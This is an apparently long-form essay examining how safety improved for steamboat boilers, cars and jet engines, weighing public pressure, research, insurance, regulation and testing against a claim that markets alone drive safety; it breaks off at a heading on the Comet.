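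James Watt's engines ran on steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch (psi), and he opposed higher pressures because he thought they would cause explosions. After his patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England built high-pressure engines anyway. Trevithick complained that Watt and his partner were exaggerating the danger to harm him, and Watt did have a commercial interest in low-pressure engines. Watt's warning was also too general to guide boiler design, because it didn't explain what made a boiler fail. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) reports that before 1832 low-pressure boilers injured more Americans than high-pressure ones did.

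### Public anger and wrong theories

Congress took an interest in boiler explosions after each big disaster and then lost it. When the Aetna exploded in New York harbour in 1824, killing 13 people, the House considered a bill for an inquiry into banning high-pressure boilers, but the bill failed. In 1830 the Helen McGregor blew up near Memphis, killing about 60, and the House told the Treasury Secretary to investigate. A bill of 1832 would have paid for federal inspections and forbidden crews to raise steam at a stop without enough water in the boiler, but it also failed. Newspapers printed hundreds of angry editorials, but owners resisted regulation. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a student paper from Harvard, lists disagreement about the causes of explosions among the obstacles in Congress.

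Senator Thomas Hart Benton, who helped defeat one bill, said that he travelled widely and had never had an accident. He always asked on boarding whether the machinery was in good order, but this method depended on the crew knowing the answer.

Public pressure persuaded engine makers to add valves that released steam at a dangerous pressure, and lead plugs that were supposed to melt if the boiler overheated. Explosions kept increasing, and people kept dying. Leveson gives two reasons. First, engineers did not understand what went on inside a boiler. Second, they had designed for careful operators, but the real ones had little training and could get more work done by overriding the devices. This case is evidence against the strong claim, because boilers remained dangerous even after the makers responded to public pressure.

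Steamboat men knew from experience that boilers tended to explode when the water was low, but they did not know why. According to one popular theory, water inside the boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen exploded. According to another, a boiler short of water filled with very hot steam, which turned any fresh water into vapour at enormous pressure. Other people blamed drunken engineers or captains who raced.

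Langlois and colleagues give a simpler explanation. Most explosions happened at or near landings. The pump that fed the boiler ran off the main shaft, so it stopped when the boat stopped, but the crew kept the fire going to have steam ready for departure. The water could then fall so low that the fire overheated and weakened the exposed metal.

### The Franklin Institute's experiments

The Treasury funded experiments by the Franklin Institute of Philadelphia, a society for the mechanical arts founded in 1824. Historians regard this as the first federal grant for scientific research. Between 1831 and 1836, a team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, tested the theories, sometimes by blowing up boilers in a quarry outside the city.

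Langlois and colleagues quote a summary of the results from the historian John G. Burke's "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966). The team found that water did not break down into hydrogen and oxygen inside a boiler. When they injected water into a boiler full of hot, unsaturated steam, the pressure fell, and it fell further as they injected more. They also showed that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure. A safety valve offers little protection against such an explosion, because it opens only when the pressure is too high, and weakened metal may fail at ordinary pressure.

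Crews checked the water level by opening small taps on the boiler, called gauge cocks, to see whether water or steam came out. The Institute also found that these taps did not show the true level, and that a glass tube was much more reliable if kept free of sediment, according to a passage of Burke quoted in a mariners' forum thread, *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*. One of the mariners explains that water under high pressure flashes into steam as it leaves the tap, so it takes an experienced operator to tell the two apart. An engineer could therefore check his boiler conscientiously and still get the level wrong.

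The Institute also published guidelines for designing and building boilers, and it urged Congress to regulate them and to set standards of experience, knowledge and character for engineers. Few people on the rivers read any of this. Apart from the version in the Institute's journal, only 500 copies of the report existed until 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a report with long extracts from it, thirteen years after the experiments ended. Some engineers were still not interested. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) relates that in December 1850 the engineer of the Knoxville turned down a pamphlet on explosions, saying that he understood his business, and that his boat blew up at its New Orleans wharf the same day. As late as 1872, a trade magazine published an article refuting the theory that electricity made boilers explode (listed in the Heating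 Museum's *Boiler Explosions*).

### The Acts of 1838 and 1852

In April 1838 the Moselle exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. That July the U.S. Congress passed its first safety law, the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*. Federal judges appointed inspectors, who had to examine each boiler every six months and certify whether, in their opinion, it was "sound and fit for use". The owner paid each inspector five dollars a visit. The Act set no maximum pressure and prescribed no test. Langlois and colleagues say that inspections were often perfunctory or fraudulent, and that even a thorough one was nearly useless without a pressure test.

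The Act relied mainly on punishment. A crew member whose negligence killed somebody faced up to ten years' hard labour, and courts had to treat an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. But victims brought few suits, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

One section did address a particular danger, the buildup of pressure while a boat was stopped. Whenever the boat stopped, the master had to open the safety valve to keep the steam near its running pressure, or pay a $200 fine. But the section did nothing about the water supply, and an open valve lets water boil away. The failed bill of 1832 had come closer to addressing the real problem, the water supply.

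The Act of 1852 was far more technical. Once a year, inspectors had to fill each boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times its working pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler will usually leak or split under this test without exploding. The Act limited working pressure to 110 psi, so the highest test pressure was 165 psi. It also required an adequate supply of feed water, iron plates stamped according to quality, and a safety valve in a locked case that the crew could not tamper with. A new federal Steamboat Inspection Service licensed engineers and pilots.

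Many western owners wanted these changes, partly because the government would now pay for inspections. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing may also have freed owners from a collective action problem, since none of them could undercut the rest by hiring unqualified engineers. At the owners' urging, Congress dropped the rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence. The second Act therefore reduced owners' legal risk from explosions, while providing much more guidance on how to prevent them.

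The table gives explosions and deaths on the western rivers, calculated from the yearly rates and mileages in Langlois and colleagues. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member carried one mile. The first Act falls between the second and third periods, and the second Act between the fourth and fifth.

| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
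|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1831 | 29 | 214 | 40 | 294 |
| 1832–1838 | 61 | 723 | 22 | 257 |
| 1839–1845 | 61 | 450 | 10 | 77 |
| 1846–1852 | 90 | 1,107 | 8 | 101 |
| 1853–1859 | 41 | 467 | 2 | 26 |

Leveson writes that the early laws failed to reduce the number of explosions, and the count was the same after 1838 as before. But people travelled twice as far, so the rate halved. It was between 20 and 26 per billion person-miles from 1833 to 1838, then dropped to 10 in 1839 and averaged about 10 for the next decade. A defender of the strong claim could cite this as evidence, because the sharp fall came just after a law that threatened punishment but contained almost no engineering.

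However, Langlois and colleagues found no significant effect of the 1838 Act once they had allowed for the long-term trend. The rate had fallen by almost half before Congress acted. Inspections were poor and lawsuits were few, so it is also hard to see how the Act would have worked, unless the Moselle and the threat of prison frightened crews into taking more care.

The fall after 1852 was steeper, and this time the statistical test did find an effect. Controlling for the trend and the age and crowding of the boats, the model of Langlois and colleagues estimates that explosions were about 65 percent lower than they would otherwise have been, and deaths about 83 percent lower. Their projection of the earlier trend gives about 130 explosions between 1853 and 1860, but fewer than 50 occurred. The percentages are rough, because the numbers are small and the paper is a first draft. The benefit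 also seems to have shrunk, because by 1860 the projected rate had fallen to 3.7 per billion while the actual rate was still 2.2.

Supporters at the time claimed even more. A letter in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* says that no passengers had died on the Mississippi and its tributaries in the first seven months. But Scientific American's *Steamboat Accidents* reports that a weak flue burst on the New World, on the Hudson, killing seven people, even though the ship's engineer was one of the most cautious in the country.

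### What else changed around 1852

Langlois and colleagues describe Burke as arguing that an unregulated system failed and enlightened regulation gradually replaced it. They reply that steamboats had been getting safer from the start, and that federal research may have done more good than federal rules. The table only partly supports their reply. Most of the improvement before the second Act came before 1840. Between 1839–1845 and 1846–1852, the explosion rate fell by only about a fifth. The death rate rose by almost a third because each explosion killed more people, so passengers who thought the rivers were becoming more dangerous in those years were right.

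Their claims about technology are better supported. In the years just before the Act, many boats acquired a "doctor", a pump that could feed the boiler while the boat was standing still. This removed the main cause of low water at landings. Wrought iron replaced cast iron in the ends of boilers, and around 1850 makers found a glass that steam would not cloud, which made the Institute's preferred gauge practical. Ownership also became more concentrated. Groups of five or more owned 32 percent of boats in 1840 but only 14 percent in 1860. A person with a large share in a boat has more reason to supervise its engineer.

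All of this helped. But new equipment spreads gradually, and the explosion rate fell by almost three quarters between 1852 and 1853. Langlois and colleagues looked for a similar break in 1848 or 1850 and found none. They think the pressure test was probably the most important part of the Act.

Officials also backed at least one device that, according to Bernhardt, apparently did not work well. The Treasury promoted the Evans safety guard, which used an alloy with a low melting point to warn of overheating, and had it fitted to hundreds of boats by 1855. Engineers called it a "humbug", and their opposition had ended its use by the early 1860s. The Treasury's experts had a fair idea of how boilers failed, but they still needed a device that worked.

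### Factory boilers, insurance and the ASME code

The Act of 1852 did not cover factory boilers, so the pressure on their owners came mostly from the market. In 1866 the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began selling insurance together with regular inspection, so its inspectors could find defects before they led to claims.

The company published its findings in a house magazine, The Locomotive. A contributor to the forum thread *Steamboat Act of 1838 and 1852*, who had read about a century of it, says it contained inspection statistics, accounts of explosions and frequent references to articles from years before. Hartford also counted explosions across the country. For 1880 it reported 170 explosions, 259 deaths and 555 injuries, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. Sawmills, planing mills and woodworking mills had 47 of the explosions,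 more than any other class of business. Counts by type of business help an insurer decide whom to charge more, but they don't help an owner find which part of his boiler is about to fail.

In 1869 Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* attributed a very large share of explosions to carelessness and mismanagement, such as leaving a valve stuck fast, rather than to the original construction. Regular inspection works well for that kind of failure but is less effective at finding a crack in a lap seam. Farm Collector, in its introduction to an 1897 American Machinist article, calls such cracks by far the most frightening cause of explosions. In a lap seam, one plate overlaps the next and rivets hold them together, so the shell is not quite round. Each rise in pressure bends the joint slightly, and a crack can grow under the overlap, where an inspector cannot see it. Boilermakers can avoid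 the bending by setting the plates edge to edge and riveting a strip over the join.

By 1897, after three decades of boiler insurance, Hartford was still counting an explosion a day. The number of boilers had grown, so the risk from each one may have been falling, and the boilers Hartford insured may have been much safer than the rest. But owners who didn't want an inspector could choose not to buy a policy.

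The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) then wrote boiler rules. According to Design World, Massachusetts made them law in 1908, and the society published the first edition of its Boiler Code in 1914. Some companies objected that government had no business interfering, and some opposed any limit on steam pressure. Not all boilermakers were hostile, however. Meier's *Revision of Boiler Laws of United States Steamboat Inspection Service* records that in 1903 their trade association was already pressing the federal steamboat inspectors to revise their rules.

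The code's effect is harder to measure than that of the Act of 1852. The earlier national totals do not show how many boilers were in use, and after 1914 factories were replacing steam engines with electric motors, which would have reduced explosions with or without the code. Explosions continued, and the Heating Museum's collection includes reports of them from the early 1930s.

### Pressure, knowledge and better steel

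In 1905, before the American rules, boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States, which had about twice the population. Leveson attributes the British record to strict standards of design, manufacture and operation, enforced from the later nineteenth century. Makers in both countries could buy good steel and read the same engineering literature, so differences in steel or knowledge can't explain much of the gap. Most of it probably came from stronger pressure in Britain to use what engineers already knew.

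Steel cannot explain the improvement on the rivers either, because steamboat boilers in the 1850s were made of wrought iron. Better iron probably helped, and the Act of 1852 encouraged it by requiring makers to stamp their plates.

The early fall in explosions on the rivers, from 40 to 22 per billion person-miles, owed little to science or law. The historian Louis Hunter, whom Langlois and colleagues quote, credits the "plodding progress" of anonymous craftsmen, who machined shafts more accurately and altered boilers so that crews could clean them in three hours instead of six. This supports the trial-and-error claim, but more than 900 people died in explosions on the western rivers between 1825 and 1838, while the craftsmen were still learning.

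The later improvement depended on both knowledge and public pressure. Neither did much good alone, because few boats had to act on the Institute's findings and public anger produced only valves and lead plugs. The pressure test combined the two. It let an inspector reject a weak boiler without knowing whether rust, thin plate or bad riveting had weakened it. But testing for strength was necessary only because a boiler could burst at its ordinary working pressure, which Bache's team had shown.

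## Cars

A car buyer in 1955 could not test what a car would do to its passengers in a crash, the way an inspector could test a boiler by pumping it full of water to see whether it held. Buyers who cannot judge quality will not pay extra for it, so American car makers competed on what a customer could see or feel, mainly styling and power. Cars in every price range grew larger, heavier, faster and more powerful between 1949 and 1959, according to *Seat Belts*, a history for the US Department of Transportation (Ronan, 1979).

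Seat belts sold badly. Nash fitted them to 40,000 cars in 1949 and reported a year later that people had used only 1,000. Many drivers believed they were safer being thrown clear of a wreck, or that a belt would trap them in a burning or sinking car. Even a customer who wanted a belt could not tell a good one from a bad one. In 1956 Consumers Union, which tests products for the public, tried 39 brands, and two-thirds failed. Buckles broke and stitching tore. The belts that failed included some that buyers could order with a new Chevrolet or Packard.

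Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, estimates that in 1966 the safety devices manufacturers had added since the mid-1950s prevented less than 1 percent of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred in cars and light trucks. His count starts too late to include hydraulic brakes and safety glass, which Old Cars Weekly's *Safety first* cites as advances of the 1930s. Still, that is a small gain for a decade in which researchers already knew a good deal about how people died in cars.

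### The second collision

Most people who wanted fewer road deaths in the 1940s tried to prevent crashes by training drivers, enforcing the law and improving roads. Hugh DeHaven, a researcher at Cornell University, instead asked why some people survive accidents. He had noticed that people sometimes lived through falls from great heights, and he looked for an explanation by studying aircraft accidents. He concluded that a vehicle should hold its passengers in place, much as good packaging protects its contents.

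A car crash involves two collisions. In the first, the car hits a tree and crumples. In the second, a fraction of a second later, the driver, who is still moving, hits the inside of the car. The damage depends largely on how much distance the body has to stop in. If a body moving at speed v slows steadily to a halt over a distance d, its deceleration is

a = v²/2d

A car that crashes at 30 miles an hour and crumples by 60 centimetres at the front slows at about 15 times the acceleration of gravity (15 g). A tightly belted driver slows with the car, but an unbelted driver keeps moving at 30 miles an hour until he hits the steering column. If the column is rigid and his chest compresses by 5 centimetres, he slows at about 180 g. If the column also collapses by 15 centimetres, this falls to about 46 g, and none of these figures depends on who caused the crash.

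In 1949 Sergeant Elmer Paul of the Indiana State Police began collecting detailed reports on how people had died in crashes they might have survived. He found that they had typically been thrown out of the car or had hit something hard inside it. Cornell then extended the work to injuries of every kind. For sixty days, patrolmen and doctors in selected counties of three states filled in long forms on every wreck. The first report, in December 1954, estimated that a fifth of the victims were hurt because they were thrown from the car, and that ejection more than doubled the risk of significant injury. It suggested seat belts and stronger door latches.

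Ford and Chrysler paid for half of Cornell's research from 1955 to 1957, but General Motors (GM) refused to contribute. GM's safety engineer, Howard Gandelot, wondered whether the people found outside their cars had opened the door and fled. He also chaired an industry committee that decided belts were not essential, citing the experience of engineers who had been driving for forty years. The committee had been impressed by tests in which drugged dogs, restrained by window-washers' belts across their stomachs, suffered internal injuries when researchers dropped them in a cage. Ford and Chrysler rejected the committee's report, and the industry never published it.

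This counts against the ordinary-engineering claim that engineers will anticipate the realistic failure modes unprompted. Cornell's work prompted Ford's engineers to start their own crash research in 1951. GM's engineers had the outsiders' evidence and argued against it.

### Ford's 1956 safety package

In September 1955 Ford began advertising its new models on safety. Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford Division, had read the Cornell studies and warned his colleagues that the government would step in if the industry did not. Every 1956 Ford had stronger door latches, a steering wheel with a recessed hub, and a mirror that was less likely to shed broken glass. Padding for the dashboard and sun visors cost extra, as did seat belts, which were a $9 option according to The Henry Ford's *New Ford Seat Belts, an Important Feature of Ford Lifeguard Design*. Ronan reports that Ford set aside a third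 of its nearly $22 million advertising budget for the campaign.

Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and by late January Ford's managers had ordered a return to styling and performance. Many in the industry concluded that safety doesn't sell.

Ronan disputes that Ford's safety campaign hurt its sales. Ford's sales fell by 25.5 percent in 1956, but industry sales fell by 26.6 percent, and Ford's share of new registrations rose slightly, from 27.6 to 28.4 percent. Some Ford officials thought the campaign had sold 200,000 extra cars. *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*, from Mac's Motor City Garage, also finds little evidence that the campaign drove customers away. These figures are weak evidence either way, because Chevrolet had restyled its cars and Ford had not, and the safety advertisements ran for only part of the year.

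Customers' orders are better evidence. Ford said that 45 percent of buyers chose the padding and one in seven chose belts, though a later count puts belts at 11 percent. Those were high figures for new options, since power steering had attracted only 4 percent of buyers in its first year. Ford ran short of belt buckles because it suddenly needed 1,000 a day from suppliers used to making 50 a month. Still, more than 85 percent of Fords were sold without belts, which is presumably what Old Cars Weekly means when it says that most people did not want to spend the money.

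Buyers did not have to choose the parts that Ford fitted as standard. Cornell's researchers later found that doors on the 1956 Fords opened up to 60 percent less often in accidents, and that the new steering wheel halved chest injuries.

Ralph Nader later claimed that GM executives had pressured Ford to drop the campaign because they thought talk of crashes would discourage people from driving. Ronan repeats the charge and estimates that the ten-year delay that followed led to 200,000 deaths. That figure is much too high. It is ten times Ford's estimate of 20,000 lives a year, which would be right only if everybody had bought and worn a belt. Kahane estimates that even in 1984, all the safety devices in American cars and light trucks together saved fewer than 5,000 lives.

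### One crash in Haddon's matrix

William Haddon, a public health physician, wanted to study road injuries the way epidemiologists study disease. Around 1970 he set out his method as a grid. The rows cover the time before, during and after a crash, and the columns cover the person, the vehicle and the surroundings.

Suppose a man who has been drinking drives home on a wet night in a 1955 car. He takes a bend too fast, skids and hits a tree at 30 miles an hour. The steering column crushes his chest, his door flies open, and he falls into the road.

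| | Driver | Car | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | He has been drinking and is driving too fast | Worn tyres slip on the wet road | The bend has no warning sign |
| During the crash | He is not wearing a belt | The steering column is rigid and the door latch breaks | A tree stands right beside the road |
| After the crash | He is bleeding heavily | Fuel leaks from the tank | Nobody comes past for half an hour, and the hospital is far away |

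The driver was at fault for drinking, as the top left-hand cell shows. Sixty years of telling people not to drink and drive had not stopped him, but most of the other cells list things that others could change to help him anyway. The highway department could cut down the tree or put a rail in front of it. The manufacturer could fit a steering column that collapses and a door latch that holds. Haddon thought people should choose among such measures by how many injuries each would prevent, without giving priority to the earliest cause.

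Filling in the grid is a simple form of hazard analysis if it's done before anybody crashes, and diagnosis if it's done afterwards. The grid doesn't show which cells matter most, so somebody needs figures like Cornell's to work that out.

### Nader's book and the Act of 1966

Nader, a young lawyer, made the public case against the car makers in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965). One chapter covered the second collision, but the book became famous for its attack on the Chevrolet Corvair, whose rear suspension he blamed for skids and rollovers. GM hired private detectives to investigate him. When this became known, the company's president had to apologise at a Senate hearing in March 1966. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act that September.

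The public anger was partly misdirected. Government tests in 1972 found that the early Corvair handled about as well as comparable cars of its time. If the law had dealt only with the complaints in the newspapers, it might have achieved little.

Instead, the Act set up a federal agency to write safety standards and required each standard to be "stated in objective terms". Haddon was the first head of the agency, which later became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The first standards took effect in January 1968. One covers the steering column that crushed the driver's chest in the example. In the test, a dummy torso hits the steering wheel at 15 miles an hour, and the force on the torso must stay below 2,500 pounds, apart from very brief peaks. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists other early requirements, including belts for all occupants, padded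 instrument panels, windscreens that a head would not go through, and dual brakes.

Congress's first boiler law, passed in 1838, prescribed no test, and Congress took another fourteen years to pass one that did. The car standards came within sixteen months of the Act. By then, research at Cornell and elsewhere had shown what most of the standards should cover. Some carmakers had improved their door latches before the law required it.

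### Counting the lives saved

Kahane, who worked for NHTSA, drew on 82 evaluations that the agency had published since 1975. A typical evaluation compares deaths in cars built just before and just after manufacturers added a particular device. He then worked backwards from the government's records of fatal crashes.

Suppose the records show that 381 belted drivers died in head-on crashes with other vehicles, in cars with airbags and collapsible steering columns. Airbags cut the risk of death in such crashes by 25.3 percent, so without them 510 would have died. Belts cut it by 42 percent, so without belts either, 879 would have died. Collapsible columns cut it by 12.1 percent, so with rigid columns as well, 1,000 would have died. From the 381 recorded deaths, we can therefore estimate that the three features together prevented another 619.

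Kahane repeated this for every kind of crash and device and estimated that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012. Seat belts account for 329,715 of them, or about 54 percent, according to the totals in Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*. Collapsible steering assemblies come next with 79,989. Removing the devices in a different order would change how many lives the model attributes to each one, but not the total.

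Occupant deaths per mile fell by 81 percent over the same period, and Kahane credits vehicles with only part of this. He calculated how dangerous the average vehicle on the road was, setting 1955 at 100. The index was 99.6 in 1960 and still above 90 in 1975, because drivers kept their old cars for years. By 2012 it was 44. A second index, for everything except the vehicle, fell to almost the same level, 43, but most of that drop came between 1965 and 1975. In that decade the baby boomers grew out of their most dangerous years of driving, and the government finished many of the interstate highways. Most of the early fall in the death rate after the 1966 Act therefore had causes other than safer vehicles.

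The largest single gain came from pressure on drivers. Between 1984 and 1988, many states began requiring people to wear the seat belts that had been in their cars for years, and the number of lives saved annually rose from 4,835 to 11,292. By then, engineers had understood ejection for thirty years and had designed the seat belt as a cheap remedy. The law already required manufacturers to install belts, but most of the benefit was unrealized until people wore them.

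In 1966 about 5.5 people, including pedestrians and cyclists, died on American roads for every 100 million miles of vehicle travel. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates the latest rate, for the first half of 2026, at 1.02, with 16,750 deaths. The rate tends to be lower in the first half of the year. For all of 2025 it was 1.10, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities* (2026), slightly higher than the 1.08 in 2014. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives a higher rate for the first half of 2026, 1.12, but the council also counts people who die up to a year after the crash.

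### Do drivers cancel the benefit?

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). He reasoned that drivers accept some risk to arrive sooner, so when a car protects them better, they drive faster or less carefully. He fitted a statistical model to the years before regulation, projected it to 1972, and found about as many deaths as it predicted. He thought regulation might have saved some people inside cars, but that more pedestrians and other people outside them had died.

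Kahane's method cannot rule this out. Suppose a thousand people die in crashes each year. If a new device halved the chance of dying in a crash, but drivers responded by having twice as many crashes, a thousand people would still die each year. A researcher using the method would start from those thousand deaths, calculate that two thousand people would have died without the device, and conclude that it had saved a thousand lives, when it had saved nobody.

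On the other hand, Peltzman was looking for a small effect. Kahane estimated that safety devices prevented about 5 percent of occupant deaths in 1972, which a model of national death rates could easily miss.

Other economists soon reran the test. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited several studies in which seat belts and the new designs had substantially reduced occupant deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found that drivers' behaviour offset some of the benefit, but the engineering effects appeared to be much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting.

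*An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* reports that most tests have found that drivers offset some of the benefit of safety features, but those tests used aggregate data, which reveal little about individual drivers. The paper's own analysis of individual drivers found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. The paper interprets this as a sign that people had traded the extra safety for quicker trips.

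Complete offsetting is hard to reconcile with later death rates. Between 1983 and 2012, Kahane's index for the vehicle fell from 87 to 44. If drivers had offset all of that improvement, the index for everything else, which includes how people drive, would have had to double, from 51 to about 100. It fell to 43. Safer roads, better medicine and less drunk driving may have hidden some offsetting, but they would have had to cut the death rate by more than half to hide all of it. Pedestrian deaths also fell, from about 8,000 in 1980 to fewer than 5,000 in 2012, so the danger did not simply shift to people on foot in those years, although pedestrian deaths have risen considerably since. Peltzman was probably right that drivers respond to safer cars, but he probably overestimated how much.

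### The small overlap test

An experimenter could measure the effect of customer pressure alone by publishing a score for only one of two similar dangers in the same car. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body that Haddon ran after leaving the government, unintentionally came close to doing this.

The IIHS crashes new cars and publishes ratings from good to poor. In its older frontal test, the moderate overlap test, 40 percent of the car's width hits a barrier, and for years almost every model had passed comfortably. In 2012 the institute added the small overlap test. Only the outer 25 percent of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour, as it might hit a tree or a utility pole. An impact this far to the side misses the main structure that absorbs energy in most frontal crashes, so the barrier can push into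 the space around the driver's legs and move the driver out of line with the airbag.

Carmakers responded quickly, though no law required them to. By June 2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those models then earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016).

Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, then ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that all had good ratings on the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 poor. The barrier pushed 13 inches further into the RAV4 than it had on the driver's side, and the door opened. On the Nissan Rogue, it went 10 inches further and tore off the pillar that holds the door hinges. Two other models looked the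 same on both sides but also let the barrier in much further on the passenger's side, probably because their makers had used stronger or thicker metal only on the driver's side.

Manufacturers might have neglected the passenger's side for other reasons. Every car has a driver and many carry no passenger, and the mountings for the pedals and steering wheel stiffen the left side anyway. The IIHS had also encouraged makers to fix the driver's side first if that was faster. But when the institute put the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V through the older moderate overlap test on the passenger's side, both did well. Countries that drive on the left run that test with the driver on the right, so a maker selling the same car around the world needs both sides to pass. Nobody else ran the small overlap test, and the RAV4 was weak in that test on the passenger's side, which nobody had been scoring.

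The seven models were a small, nonrandom sample, but later results point the same way. The IIHS announced that it might start rating passenger-side protection, and did so in 2017. The midsize cars it tested that year did far better than the earlier SUVs, and many had improved passenger airbags. "Clearly, some manufacturers were paying attention," Becky Mueller of the IIHS said in The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017). Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test* reports that five of seven small SUVs were rated good in a later round.

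In 1956, customers who wanted a safer car had to take an interest in door latches. Later buyers could choose a car that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) rated good over one it rated poor. To that extent the market works as the strong claim says, because buyers can push makers to improve safety without knowing the failure mode. But IIHS engineers had to identify the failure mode and devise a way to score it, and makers then fixed what the score covered.

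The institute's side-impact test has a similar history. About one model in five earned a good rating when the test began in 2003, and almost all do now, according to IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test*. Drivers of cars with a good rating are 70 percent less likely to die in a driver-side crash than drivers of cars with a poor one. When the institute tried a harder version of the test on 20 small SUVs that all had good ratings under the old one, their results ranged widely.

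## Jet engines and airliners

LeCun's turbojet did become very reliable. Early jet engines shut down in flight about 90 times per 100,000 hours of running, according to AirlineRatings, a website for passengers, while the General Electric GE90 does so about once per million hours. SKYbrary's *Engine Failure During Takeoff* gives a rate of about 40 per 100,000 hours in the 1960s and less than 1 for current engines. American airliners had about 15 shutdowns per 100,000 engine hours in 1972.

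### A reward for reliability

For decades, American airlines could not fly a two-engine aircraft more than an hour from the nearest suitable airport, which ruled out direct routes across most oceans. According to Smithsonian Magazine, regulators relaxed the distance rules as jets proved reliable. In 1964 they exempted three-engine jets, and the international limit for two-engine aircraft rose from 60 minutes to 90. From 1985, regulators let two-engine aircraft fly further if their engines had a good enough record. To fly three hours from an airport, an airline could have no more than 2 engine shutdowns per 100,000 engine hours, and by about 2000 the fleet's rate was 1, according to Defense Daily.

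When an aircraft has two engines, making each one more reliable reduces the chance of losing both by an even larger factor. Suppose a twin-engine aircraft makes an eight-hour flight and could be three hours from an airport when an engine stops. At the early rate of 90 shutdowns per 100,000 hours, it would lose one engine on about 1.4 percent of flights, and the other would then have a 0.27 percent chance of stopping before the aircraft landed. Both engines would therefore fail on about 1 flight in 26,000. At a rate of 1 shutdown per 100,000 hours, both would fail on about 1 flight in 200 million. Cutting the shutdown rate by a factor of 90 thus makes losing both engines about 8,000 times less likely.

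This assumes that the engines fail independently. In 1983 mechanics left the same oil seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet, and all three lost their oil over the sea. The crew restarted one and landed in Miami. Airlines now try to avoid having one mechanic do the same job on both engines of a twin-engine jet before a long flight.

In aviation, the shutdown limit is the best evidence for the strong claim because it gives airlines a valuable reward for reliability without specifying any failure mode. But an airline that exceeds the limit has to look for common causes and report its findings within 30 days, and the engine maker needs those findings to know which part to change.

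Engine makers must also provoke particular failures on the ground. In one test, engineers cut off a fan blade at full speed, usually with an explosive charge. The casing must contain the fragments, and the mounts must hold the engine. In another, they fire dead birds into the intake. A large bird may ruin the engine as long as the damage doesn't endanger the aircraft, but after a flock of medium-sized birds, the engine must still produce three-quarters of its thrust. AirlineRatings also describes a test in which engineers pour in 4.5 tons of water a minute, followed by three-quarters of a ton of hail in 30 seconds.

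Accidents prompted some of these tests. After an airliner flew into a flock of starlings at Boston in 1960, killing 62 people, the government developed bird-strike standards. The geese that stopped both engines of a US Airways jet over New York in 2009 were heavier than the birds the engine makers had to use in their tests.

LeCun doubted that engine makers have separate safety groups. American rules require a separate safety analysis, whether or not a separate group does it. The maker must work out the consequences of every failure it can reasonably expect, and show that the hazardous ones will happen no more than about once in ten million hours.

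### The disc at Sioux City

The most dangerous engine failures throw metal out through the casing. This happened 30 times to American airliners in 1972 alone, so engineers had long known about it when the fan disc in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst over Iowa on 19 July 1989. The fragments disabled all three of the hydraulic systems that moved the aircraft's control surfaces. The crew steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines and reached the runway at Sioux City, but the aircraft broke up on landing, and 112 of the 296 people aboard died.

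The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents but cannot make rules, traced the failure to a flaw that had formed when a supplier melted the titanium about 18 years earlier. Too much nitrogen had left a small, brittle spot in the metal. The spot opened into a cavity, and a crack grew from it a little with each flight. United had inspected the disc six times with a fluorescent dye that seeps into cracks. At the last inspection, 760 flights before the accident, the crack was probably about half an inch long, and the inspectors missed it.

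Once investigators knew what to look for, airlines examined discs in other engines with ultrasound, which can find flaws below the surface. They found similar defects in at least two more engines. The DC-10's maker added a valve to keep tail damage from draining all the hydraulic fluid. After another fractured fan hub killed two passengers at Pensacola in 1996, the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), extended more sensitive inspections to many other rotating parts.

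Engine discs still burst occasionally. One burst during take-off in Chicago in 2016 because its nickel alloy had a flaw that inspectors could hardly have found. The aircraft caught fire, and everybody escaped.

The manufacturer and the FAA had considered the loss of all three hydraulic systems so unlikely that pilots had no procedure for it. The aircraft had three systems in case one or two failed, but all three ran through the tail, close enough together for one burst disc to cut them all.

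### The Comet

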